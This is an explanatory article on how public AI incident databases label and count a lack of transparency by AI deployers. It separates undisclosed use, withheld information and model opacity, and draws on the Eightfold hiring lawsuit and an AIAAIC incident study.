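# Lack of Transparency by AI Deployers as an Incident Category

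## What the label means and where it is used

Two public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), record opacity as something that went wrong, much as they record a crash, a false arrest or a biased score. Editors at both write a short record of each case from public sources, mostly press coverage. Annotators then read the reports on the case and classify it, and can attach labels, including one for a lack of transparency.

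The label can mean that an organisation hid its use of a system, that it withheld how the system works, or that the model itself cannot be explained. Hiding a system is quite different from openly using one that nobody understands, but a reader cannot tell from the word "transparency" on a record which is meant.

### The two databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the database's *About* page. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true, so a transparency label is not a finding that anyone concealed anything.

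In March 2026 the AIID had 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) took that count from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project that re-labels AIID records. The tracker probably runs somewhat behind the database, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) has 1,460 incidents only a month later. By the end of July the editors had reached incident number 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The true count is a little lower, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

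Growth of this kind is a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong. Atherton, the lead editor, added a cluster of cases from Kosovo because reports about an election there made him curious about the local press, and he warns readers not to infer frequency from such clusters. He has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next named person on the leaderboard has contributed 93. The number of transparency labels in the AIID therefore depends a good deal on what a few people looked for.

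AIAAIC started in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in its catalogue of AI tools, and is now an open public-interest collection, independent of government and industry. The non-profit initiative of the same name curates it by hand and admits controversies as well as incidents. Its size is harder to state than the AIID's. It had some 700 entries in 2021. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's own classification of harms is based on over 2,000 real incidents. The most recent figure, from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), is 2,872 distinct incidents for AIAAIC and the AIID combined, dated from January 2016 to early September 2026. Many cases probably appear in both collections, since the separate figures add up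 to well over that.

AIAAIC accepts cases of pure secrecy more readily than AIID does. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases of demonstrable harm, or cases in which the "actual or perceived opacity" of a system or its governance seems to have contributed to a controversy or backlash. AIID editors first look for a harm or near harm, then ask whether it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An employer that scored applicants secretly but accurately would be a doubtful case under that test. The editors do not apply it rigidly, though. Incident 1512, for example, concerns two Australian newspapers that withdrew an opinion article after undisclosed use of the AI assistant Copilot.

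AIID and AIAAIC can include only concealment that has become public. AIID bases its records on public documents, and AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires an event that "becomes public" (reproduced in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

### Deployer and developer

A deployer is an organisation or person, such as an employer, a shop or a police force, that uses an AI system in its own activity. A developer builds the system or puts it on the market; the EU AI Act calls this party a "provider". One company can be both.

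Definitions of "deployer" differ. Atherton and McGregor count anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, including attackers. The EU AI Act defines the term more narrowly, as use of a system under one's own authority, and excludes people who use AI privately. In a case from April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues, who follow the Act, count only Meta, as both deployer and provider. It would be odd to fault the hackers for a lack of transparency in the sense that concerns an applicant or a customer, because that complaint applies to a deployer who makes decisions about people and owes them some account of how.

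The distinction also matters because a deployer may know little about the system it uses. A firm that buys a system relies on the developer to explain how it works, and the developer can change the system without telling its customers. Allmendinger and colleagues found some evidence of this in companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must set out material risks to investors. Companies had already disclosed the kind of risk involved in 58% of cases where they had provided the system, compared with 24% where they had only deployed it. They suggest that deployers may fold AI risks into general warnings about defective products. The comparison is only indirect evidence of what deployers could tell the people they make decisions about, because the filings are written for investors.

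### Three meanings, one hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software to score applicants for store jobs. This example is hypothetical, but plausible. AIID Incident 1575 concerns an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants for employers.

Undisclosed use means that people affected by an AI system do not learn that it is in use. For example, a company tells a rejected applicant that its recruiters read her application with care, when software had discarded it before any recruiter saw it.

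Withheld information means that people know an AI system is being used, but the deployer does not reveal how it works or how it reached a result. For example, an employer might say in its job adverts that software scores every application, but refuse to tell an applicant her score or what went into it.

Model opacity means that nobody, including the deployer, can readily explain how the model reaches its outputs. The chain discloses the score, the data and the developer's manual, but neither it nor the developer can tell the applicant why she scored 41 out of 100.

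The same tool can have all of these problems, and one may hide another. A firm that cannot explain its model, for example, has a motive to keep quiet about using it. But the problems need different fixes. The chain could end the undisclosed use by adding one line to the job advert, and much of the withholding by answering a letter. Fixing the opacity would take a simpler model or better tools for explaining the current one. A critic may fairly hold the chain responsible for buying an opaque model to decide who gets a job, but an annotator who records the opacity as concealment has misdescribed what happened.

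### From notice to redress

Redress means correction, compensation or another remedy for a person harmed by a decision. To get it from the supermarket chain, the rejected applicant has to complete a sequence:

1. She must know that a system had a hand in the decision.
2. She must get evidence of what it did in her case, such as her score, the data behind it and the pass mark.
3. She must contest the result, which in practice means giving a reason why it is wrong.
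4. She must reach someone who can correct it, with the authority to change the decision and enough information to change it well.

Undisclosed use stops the sequence at notice, so the later steps fail too. To a job applicant, a rejection by software looks like any other rejection. If the tool has misread her employment dates, she has no reason to ask what dates it used. She might complain about the recruiter, who can truthfully say that he bears her no ill will. She also can't find other applicants with the same problem, because they too believe a person rejected them.

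Outsiders sometimes reveal AI systems that deployers have not disclosed. Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), an article in a public relations magazine, lists researchers, leaks by employees, hackers, freedom of information requests, public inquiries and lawsuits among the ways hidden systems come to light. These routes can be slow, and a job applicant may learn that a system was used only after the job has been filled. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date the harm began with the date in the database for incidents where they knew both. The database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of the incidents it was at least 485 days later. These figures cover incidents of every kind, not just those involving concealed systems, so they give only a rough idea of the delay.

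Deployers seldom report incidents to investors. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with securities filings, the companies had reported 33, or 1.7%. This does not prove that the people affected heard nothing, because a company may leave out of its filings an incident too small to matter to shareholders but still tell its customers.

When information is withheld, the applicant has notice but lacks evidence. She can complain only that the result seems unfair. The chain, which holds the evidence, may investigate and correct the result, but her redress then depends on the goodwill of the party she is complaining about. There are respectable reasons for withholding some information. Applicants who know the scoring rule can tailor their applications to it, and the developer may regard the rule as a trade secret. Those reasons are much weaker for the facts the tool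 used about her, which could include a plain mistake such as a wrong date. If the developer has also withheld the tool's workings from the chain, even a well-meaning personnel manager has little basis for checking the result.

Model opacity causes harm when a person scored by a tool tries to contest the result. She knows her score and can check the data for errors, which helps a good deal. But she cannot see how the tool reached the score, so she cannot show that it gave too much weight to a gap in her career. Opacity also makes errors harder to correct, because a manager who overrules the score cannot tell whether doing so removes an error or introduces one.

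Still, people can show that an opaque system is faulty without explaining it. One incident in the data of Allmendinger and colleagues is a 2020 study in which Stanford researchers ran 19.8 hours of recorded speech through five commercial speech recognition systems. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. To establish that, the researchers needed the systems and a suitable set of recordings, but not an explanation of each transcription. Somebody could test the hiring tool similarly, with matched applications, and the result would support a complaint even if no one could explain a single score. This only works if the tester knows which system to test and has access to it. Undisclosed use therefore prevents the best way around model opacity, which is a reason to regard it as the most damaging of the three for redress.

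Full openness would not guarantee a remedy either. Popchanovska and colleagues searched 9,705 news articles on AI incidents for any action taken in response, and found one they could classify in 6,893 articles. Most of the remaining 29% or so mentioned no response, though articles written in the first days of a story could hardly report a later one. Their categories of response include denial, in which the organisation rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred, so an applicant could know everything about the tool and still be refused a remedy. Allmendinger and colleagues say that companies that did change course were pressed to do so by courts, regulators or the press, and that disclosure by itself had not been enough. Meta, for example, shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

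### What AIAAIC asked for, and what the labels cover

AIAAIC stated its position on transparency in the *Influence* article of August 2021, two years after the repository began as a private project on reputational risk. It said that everyone should know when they are using an AI or algorithmic system, or when one is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them. It also said that people should understand how the system works, appreciate its impact and be able to make informed decisions based on clear and timely information. The first requirement addresses undisclosed use. The second covers both withheld information and model opacity, and does not distinguish deployers who will not explain a system from those who cannot. The statement does not mention contesting a result or having it corrected, so a deployer could meet it in full and still give a rejected job applicant no way to challenge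 the decision.

Similar labels in other classifications focus more on the model. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a classification of risks that researchers also apply to AIID records, has a category called "Lack of transparency or interpretability" under the heading of AI system safety, failures and limitations. In the codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues wrote for it, the category covers harm that arose because nobody could explain or audit the system's decisions. That wording fits model opacity well and withheld information fairly well. It covers undisclosed use only if one argues that people cannot audit a system they have never heard of. Their coders also had to choose one main risk for each incident, so a secret hiring tool that discriminated would most likely be counted under discrimination, and the totals would not include the secrecy.

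The AIID's own transparency label belongs to a different set, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed GMF to record what a system was for, how its developers built it and why it failed. Sidhu and colleagues describe the failures in that set as technical causes. The GMF label is broader than concealment by deployers, because it can apply to an incident in which nobody hid anything.

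## How annotators apply the label

News reports seldom explain why an AI system went wrong, so an annotator who assigns a GMF failure label usually has to infer the cause. In February 2023, Pittaras and McGregor presented a procedure for this in a workshop paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The procedure starts with the system's purpose, which reports nearly always mention, and works towards the technical cause of the harm.

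### From a news report to a failure cause

The annotator reads the reports on an incident and then works through these steps:

1. She labels the goal, meaning what the system was for, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition".
2. She retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal and looks at the methods other annotators assigned to them.
3. She infers the method, meaning how the developer built the system, from the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge of similar systems.
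4. She extends the search to earlier incidents with the same method.
5. She infers the failure cause from all of this material, including the failure labels on the earlier incidents.

Annotators link each label to a snippet, a passage in a report that supports the label, and add a comment explaining their reasons. They also mark the label "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure almost certainly contributed to what went wrong, and a potential one probably did.

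Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the procedure on AIID Incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The reports make it clear that the system's goal was translation. A search for other translation incidents returns one about gender bias in Google Translate and one about a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. One report mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, which supports the method label "Neural Network". Experts know that translation systems do badly in languages and dialects with little training data, so the annotator lists "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data" as failure causes and does not apply the label "Lack of Transparency".

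Suppose a newspaper reports that the hiring tool of the hypothetical supermarket chain from the previous section rejects older applicants unusually often, that applicants did not know about the tool, and that the chain refused to explain the scores. The annotator labels the goal as screening applicants and finds earlier hiring incidents. The report doesn't describe the model, so she marks a likely method as potential. She might also mark "Distributional Bias" as potential, since a skewed set of past hires would explain the pattern. She can then mark "Lack of Transparency" as known and support it with the sentence about applicants being unaware of the tool, the sentence about the chain's refusal, or an expert's remark that nobody can explain such models. The label would be the same each time, although the first snippet describes undisclosed use, the second withheld information, and the third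 model opacity.

Only the snippet and the comment in a GMF record would therefore preserve the difference. Pittaras and McGregor wanted every label to have a comment with adequate reasoning, but under the GMF page's instructions annotators add one only "if needed". The page lists the label fields as searchable in the database's Discover tool, but not the snippets or comments. A researcher who filters for "Lack of Transparency" gets all three kinds of case and has to open each record to separate them.

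### A label without a written definition

Pittaras and McGregor intended each label to have a short name and a description of up to 30 words, to give annotators its exact meaning. Their paper contains no such description for "Lack of Transparency", and the GMF page defines the field in which the label appears but not the label itself.

The paper illustrates only one use of the label. To explain why one incident may need several failure labels, it describes a system with "Distributional Bias" that nobody can correctly diagnose or fix because of the "Lack of Transparency" of the underlying model. Nobody in this example has concealed anything, so the label covers model opacity.

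Without a definition, annotators probably rely on earlier labels, which they retrieve as part of the procedure. If the first annotators of hiring incidents used the label for secret scoring, later ones would tend to do the same, while annotators of driving incidents might use it for unexplained models. Each group could apply the label consistently but mean something different by it.

Annotators can also mistake thin press coverage for a lack of transparency by the deployer. Pittaras and McGregor attribute strong disagreement between annotators to systems and failure causes that are opaque, ambiguous or hard to diagnose. But annotators may also disagree because a journalist left out a technical detail that the developer had published. In that case the deployer did not withhold that detail, and the label would be a mistake.

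The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) set a stricter standard for new sets of labels. Their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes about classification, preferably with guidance or examples. GMF was already in the database by then. "Lack of Transparency" would have trouble meeting that standard as it stands.

### What the pilot and the counts show

Pittaras and McGregor tried GMF on 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time, with PhD-level researchers and engineers as annotators. The annotators assigned each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of all labels as known and 51.32% as potential.

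The failure labels were probably less certain than the even split between known labels and informed guesses suggests. The percentages and averages imply 304 labels, of which 148 were known. If the annotators knew every goal, as the authors suggest they nearly always do, then only about 39% of the method and failure labels were known.

Annotators took 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they had to create new labels, and three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. Three to five minutes is enough to read a few articles, but hardly enough to establish whether a company was unwilling or unable to explain its system.

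In July 2026 the GMF page listed "Lack of Transparency" as a known technical failure in 42 incidents, the third-highest count. It showed only the five most frequent labels of each kind:

| Known technical failure | Incidents | Potential technical failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
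| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

"Lack of Transparency" does not appear among the potential failures, so annotators marked it as potential in at most 15 incidents. They are evidently surer of it than of "Distributional Bias", which they marked as known in 39 incidents and potential in 25. One explanation is that journalists can directly observe secrecy or a refusal to answer, whereas annotators have to infer bias in the training data. If so, many of the 42 incidents may involve undisclosed use or withheld information, despite the example in the paper. But annotators might be just as sure that a neural network is hard to explain, so the counts alone do not establish this.

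They also don't show how common a lack of transparency is. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that only 188 of more than 750 incidents had any GMF labels. Dividing 42 by 188 gives 22%, and dividing it by the 1,366 incidents that Krawczyk and colleagues give for March 2026 gives 3%. Neither is a proper rate, because the count of 188 is nearly two years older than the count of 42, and most of the 1,366 incidents may never have had a GMF annotator.

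The annotated incidents also seem to differ from the rest. Autonomous driving is their most frequent known goal, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers the AIID more fully, the most frequent purpose is making deepfake videos. A share calculated from the annotated incidents would therefore describe a different mix of systems from the one in the database today.

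### Whether concealment is a technical failure

GMF puts the label under the heading "AI Technical Failure". One objection is that hiding a system is a management decision that no engineer could fix. If the supermarket chain starts telling applicants about its hiring tool, the tool will still give them the same scores.

But choice alone cannot be the problem, because "Limited Dataset" is also on the list, and a developer may also choose to train a model on too little data, perhaps to save money. That choice makes the model's outputs worse, whereas concealment leaves them unchanged and makes people less likely to notice a bad one and get it corrected. Pittaras and McGregor define failure causes as technical reasons for harm that may arise in a system's design, engineering, specifications or construction. A hiring tool's lack of any record of how it reached a score fits that definition, but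 a manager's decision not to mention the tool in the job advert does not.

One reply in the paper is that an incident can have several failure causes. Lack of transparency can then be listed alongside bias as the reason the bias went uncorrected, even if it doesn't explain the malfunction. This works well for the paper's own example but badly when the tool scored people accurately and the only complaint was secrecy, because no malfunction occurred.

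They also designed the labels as open tags, with no fixed list, so that the set could change as researchers' views did. The labels seem to have changed a little, since the worked example uses "Limited Training Data" and the current page has the similar "Limited Dataset". Annotators could in principle add a tag for undisclosed use, but somebody would then have to reread the existing incidents and sort them. Otherwise, the old label would still combine undisclosed use with other kinds of incident.

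Pittaras and McGregor come closest to conceding the objection in their plans for future work. They note that the labels so far reflect the perspective of machine learning research engineers, and that safe systems need organisational processes as well as good design. They planned to add the perspectives of experts in ethics, philosophy and AI governance. More than three years later, the GMF page still described failure causes as technical reasons for a system's failure.

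Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper on lessons for editors. In it, Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a tension between GMF's technical focus and a database that includes harms without any technical failing, such as those from deepfakes. Their simple solution is to let annotators skip GMF for such incidents. That would keep the heading accurate, but a hiring tool that worked as intended and was kept secret would get no GMF label, so the count for "Lack of Transparency" would leave out some of the clearest cases of concealment.

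The AIID's current editorial guide has no obvious category for these cases either. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors consider misuse, failure and security as overlapping aids to analysis. Misuse means intentionally using AI to cause or facilitate harm, but an employer with a secret hiring tool usually just wants cheaper recruitment. Failure means that a system does something harmful contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, but the hiring tool may be doing its task well. The guide also warns that calling a system "implicated" in an incident does not prove a technical defect, a distinction that the GMF heading blurs.

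The objection is therefore valid against the heading, but it is not a reason to stop recording concealment. A separate label would need careful wording, because under the 2025 policy categories should describe incidents without blaming anyone. "Concealment by deployer" is close to an accusation. "People affected not informed" would record the same fact, and annotators could check it against the reports without guessing at motives.

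### AIAAIC's fields and its list of harms

AIAAIC used to have a separate field for transparency. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak) compared the fields of three AI incident databases in 2022, when AIAAIC had over 850 entries. AIAAIC's records had one field for general issues and another called "Issue(s) – Transparency"; the AIID fields in the comparison included nothing similar. The paper does not define the transparency field or list its permitted values, so it is unclear whether the field separated secrecy from unexplained models. A separate field does at least prompt an editor to consider transparency in every case, even when the main complaint is about something else.

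By late 2024, AIAAIC no longer had a separate field for transparency. An appendix to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) defines AIAAIC's fields, including a single issues field that covers concerns about a system, its governance or its technology, and concerns about third parties. Transparency presumably became one possible entry in that field. On its submission form, AIAAIC asks submitters to name the issue and gives transparency as the first example. Because the field includes governance, an editor can record a deployer's silence without calling it a technical failure.

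The appendix defines a separate field for harms, meaning actual negative impacts. AIAAIC's working group published a detailed list of harms in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024), and opacity is not on it. The paper defines harm as damage to third parties that results from the use of a system. It sorts harms into nine types, such as physical, financial and reputational, and deliberately keeps them separate from causes and risks. Its introduction mentions opacity as one reason why harms are hard to identify.

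The nearest entry is "Loss of right to information", but it concerns information held by public bodies. It might cover a police force that refuses to explain its face recognition system, but not a supermarket chain that refuses to explain a score. The rejected applicant's case would more likely go under "Opportunity loss", which includes losing a chance to get a job, or under "Discrimination" if the tool was biased. "Autonomy/agency loss" might also fit, since it includes losing the ability to make informed decisions.

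A list of harms can reasonably omit opacity if opacity matters only for its consequences. An applicant whom a secret tool correctly rejected would not have got the job anyway. But AIAAIC's position in 2021 was that people should know when a system is assessing them, which suggests that the secrecy still wrongs her. An annotator who agrees could use "Breach of ethics/values/norms", an entry for actual or perceived violations of society's standards, but it is too broad to use for counting secret systems.

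Annotators mark these harms as "actual" if public sources explicitly state that they happened, and "potential" if the sources suggest that they are reasonably likely to happen. GMF's similar labels, "known" and "potential", instead record how sure an annotator is about a cause. An applicant's lost job could therefore be an actual harm with only a potential technical explanation.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their definitions more systematically than Pittaras and McGregor did in the GMF pilot. Between February and April 2024 the working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. They compared one another's choices and revised definitions that had led to different answers. Their software also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when annotators agree perfectly. Pittaras and McGregor published no measure of agreement for their 41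 incidents. However, everyone who took part in the AIAAIC test belonged to the working group, and outsiders might agree less.

### Labels assigned by machine

Software can label far more incidents than volunteers can. The MIT tracker, which includes the category "Lack of transparency or interpretability", uses a large language model to classify the raw reports in the AIID. Arcola AI built and runs the software, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Users can see a confidence level for each incident's classification. Using software avoids GMF's patchy coverage, but the model relies on the same press reports as a human annotator, so it has no better evidence when an article does not make clear whether a company refused to explain its system or was unable to.

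Totals produced by software can also change. One MIT AI Risk Repository page puts 26% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk class, while another gives 35%. New incidents or a change in the software could explain the difference. Anyone who quotes a count for the transparency category should therefore give its date.

The OECD's monitor has a broader label, "Transparency & explainability". The monitor draws on articles from outside news outlets and aggregators, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software assigns the label to deepfakes as well as to systems that make decisions about people. There is a case for grouping these, because someone who watches a fake video of a politician does not know that AI produced it, much as a job applicant may not know that AI scored her. But the viewer needs to learn that the video is fake, while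 the applicant needs an explanation of her score and a way to contest it.

The two classifications can therefore treat the same event differently. In the MIT tracker, a deepfake used to defraud someone would most naturally belong under "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which had 329 incidents in one version. In the OECD's monitor, it could also count as a transparency incident. A higher transparency total there might reflect more deepfakes, even if employers, shops and police forces had become no more secretive.

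## What deployers concealed and how it came out

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers such as PayPal and Microsoft choose whom to interview. Their case is the closest real one to that of the hypothetical supermarket chain. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (Kulp, 2026) reports that Eightfold disputes the claims, so the secrecy remains an allegation.

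### Scores that applicants never saw

According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Eightfold's software gives each job applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. The software compares the applicant's skills and past job titles with the vacancy, and the applicant's profile with those of the hiring manager and of employees who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs then makes a prediction from these comparisons, and the employer sees a ranked list of applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that nobody told them about this process, showed them the result or let them dispute it. They also believe that Eightfold added data they had never supplied, such as their social media profiles and location.

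The secrecy was not complete, even by their account. The link Kistler used to apply to PayPal contained "eightfold.ai/careers", and Bhaumik's sign-in for Microsoft also led to an Eightfold site. Anyone who looked up the name could find a post by an Eightfold engineer explaining the scoring step by step. But Kistler would not have learned from it that PayPal had scored her, or what her score was.

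The complaint does not explain how the two women came to suspect that they had been scored. Both know the technology better than most applicants do. Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, some of it in AI. One of the jobs Bhaumik applied for at Microsoft was in responsible AI, and she received an automated rejection two days later. A shop worker would probably have been less likely to notice a vendor's name in a web address and realise what it meant.

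Neither woman got an interview for any of the jobs she applied for through Eightfold. They cannot show that a low score was the reason, because they have never seen their scores. California's law on consumer reports partly solves this problem. An agency that breaks it owes the person her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, so she doesn't have to prove that the score kept her from getting the job.

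Any redress for applicants depends on whether the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to Eightfold. The Act requires agencies that compile reports on people for employers to let those people see and correct the reports. The Senate committee behind it reasoned that people who do not know they lost a job because of a report have no chance to answer it. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it is not a reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide. Kistler and Bhaumik had already disputed part of this argument by citing Eightfold's privacy policy, under which the company also takes data from LinkedIn, GitHub and similar sites.

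Eightfold could win that argument without showing that any applicant knew about her score. The case had reached a federal court by late April, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). A later overview by another law firm, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, still treats it as an open question whether the act covers such scores.

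Eightfold is the only defendant, although the employers made the decisions and were in contact with the applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that PayPal and Microsoft gave them no copy of the report before turning them down. Part of their claim against Eightfold is that it supplied the scores without first making the employers certify that they would give notice. If they are right, the developer and the deployers each failed to tell applicants something that the other could also have told them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1575* (2026) reflects this by listing Eightfold both as the developer and as a deployer alongside PayPal and Microsoft.

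In late November 2026 the incident had no GMF label or other classification. Its title includes the words "Allegedly Secretly Scored", so a text search would find it, but a filter for "Lack of Transparency" would not. In his roundup, Atherton grouped it with economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms.

The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, allege undisclosed use and withheld information. They also call Eightfold's machine learning "opaque", which may mean only that applicants can't see how it works, not that the model itself is hard to interpret, since the engineer describes the features as interpretable and the scoring as explainable in the post.

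### Police, face databases and a shop

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, by Hilda Hadan and three colleagues, analyses 202 incidents dated 2023 and 2024 from the AIAAIC Repository. The paper does not name the organisations, but its examples show people losing the chance of redress at different points.

One regional police office secretly tested analytics software on the personal data of real citizens. The police did not realise that the software could link several databases and uncover far more than they had meant to look for, so even an honest notice would not have helped the citizens much.

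A face recognition company built its database from pictures of internet users without their consent. Most of them presumably never knew they were in it, and when people asked for the data the company held on them, it failed to comply. European regulators penalised the company, which may have deterred it, but fines alone do not compensate the people in the database.

In four other cases, AI developers refused to correct false outputs and withheld details of a system's design, evaluation and operation from government agencies. The people affected had at least some notice, since somebody had complained about a specific error, but the agencies that might have helped them get it corrected lacked the evidence.

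The last case involves no reported concealment. Face recognition in a shop misidentified a woman as a banned shoplifter. She knew what she was accused of and showed staff three forms of photo identification, but nobody there was willing to correct the mistake. They still accused her of theft and asked her to leave. Hadan and colleagues attribute this to excessive trust in AI.

| Case | Kind of concealment | Where redress failed | Database and classification |
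|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold's applicant scores | Undisclosed use and withheld information, both alleged | Notice, then evidence | AIID, no GMF label |
| Police software test | Undisclosed use | Notice | AIAAIC, privacy or ethics |
| Face recognition database | Undisclosed use, then withheld information | Notice, then evidence | AIAAIC, privacy or ethics |
| Developers that refused corrections | Withheld information | Evidence and correction | AIAAIC, privacy or ethics |
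| Woman accused in a shop | None reported | Correction | AIAAIC, privacy or ethics |

The AIAAIC cases have that classification because the researchers selected incidents that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Some may also have had a transparency label, but incidents labelled only for transparency would not have been included, which makes the study hard to use for measuring concealment.

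None of the five cases is clearly one of model opacity, the meaning Pittaras and McGregor chose to illustrate the GMF label. Five cases are too few to show how common model opacity is. But journalists will report a secret or a refusal on its own, while they usually write about an unexplained model only when there is some other harm.

### Who made the incidents public

Two of the researchers read the incident reports in weekly batches, coded each batch independently and then met to settle their disagreements. They recorded, among other things, who had first brought each incident to public attention:

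| Source of disclosure | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| Media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Deployers | 4 | 2% |
| Organisations holding large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Well-intentioned hackers | 2 | 1% |
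| Not specified | 14 | 7% |

Some incidents had more than one source. Victims and the public are the largest single source, but the largest of Hadan and colleagues' four groups is the one that combines media, authorities and researchers, with 108 incidents, or 53%. Hadan and colleagues call victims and the public the largest group, which is wrong by their own figures. Which group is largest matters for concealment because victims can report only what they notice.

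Victims were the main source for incidents in which an organisation introduced an AI tool that caused unintended harm or a backlash, where the effects were visible. Outside investigators were the main source for incidents in which organisations reused personal data to run an AI feature (up to 21 of 32) or used unlawful or otherwise problematic tools (up to 12 of 17). The police software test is a case of data reuse, and citizens have little to notice when police run their records through a program at headquarters.

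Deployers disclosed only four of the 202 incidents. Whistleblowers disclosed fewer, although employees are often the only people outside management who know a hidden system exists.

Publicity did not reliably lead to a remedy. The most frequent consequence was criticism or public backlash, in 111 incidents. Sanctions or corrections followed in 74 incidents (37%), including fines, arrests, new privacy controls and withdrawn products. The researchers have no separate category for compensation or reversed decisions, the kinds of redress that matter to a rejected applicant, so the number of incidents that led to either was probably well below 74.

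### What "lack of transparency" meant in the AIAAIC cases

The researchers traced 117 incidents (58%) to organisational causes, 69 to human causes such as deliberate misuse, and 25 to technical faults in the AI. An incident could have several causes. The most common organisational cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, with 81 incidents, or 40% of the whole sample.

That 40% is the share of AI incidents in which users were not adequately informed about how AI systems collect, process or use their data, not the share in which somebody hid an AI system. The definition is broader than concealment of a system because it would cover a company that tells its users about a new AI feature but trains it on their old posts without asking. It is also narrower, since a supermarket chain that secretly uses AI to score applicants, based only on what they wrote on the form, would fit less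 comfortably.

Most of the category seems to concern data. It includes 25 incidents in which organisations reused data to train AI and 24 in which they reused it to run AI functions. If none of these overlap, they make up 49 of the 81 incidents, or 60%. Complaints about reuse for training mainly concern privacy or ownership, because usually no decision has been made about the person whose photographs helped train a model. Reuse to run AI functions includes both the police test, which could have led to decisions about individuals, and features that use customers' data to recommend products.

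The category includes false assurances as well as silence. In several incidents, social media platforms automatically opted users into AI training through designs the researchers call deceptive. The researchers put six incidents involving vague or contradictory policies in a separate category. In one of these, a privacy notice promised never to share users' conversations with advertisers, while the company shared and sold data on their behaviour. A reader studying concealment might reasonably count that case too.

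Not all the responsible parties are deployers. Hadan and colleagues attribute 38 of the 81 incidents to AI developers and their partners. The counts are safer to use than the percentages, because the first version of the paper gives those 38 incidents as 14% in one place and 21% in another, when 38 of 202 is 19%.

The sample also probably missed many relevant incidents. The researchers found 622 AIAAIC records for 2023 and 2024, and kept the 210 with privacy or ethics labels before removing duplicates. They then checked 20 of the remaining records at random and found that 12 also met their definitions. They kept to the labelled cases because those 12 raised similar themes. That is a fair reason in a study of what kinds of incident occur, but not in a count. If the same proportion held for all the unlabelled records, about 250 more incidents would have qualified, which is more than the study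 included. A check of 20 records gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that even a well-used label can miss half the relevant cases.

### Concealment that nobody discovers

The databases contain only incidents in which the concealment was discovered. The missing incidents are a worse problem than missing labels, which a researcher could fix by reading every record.

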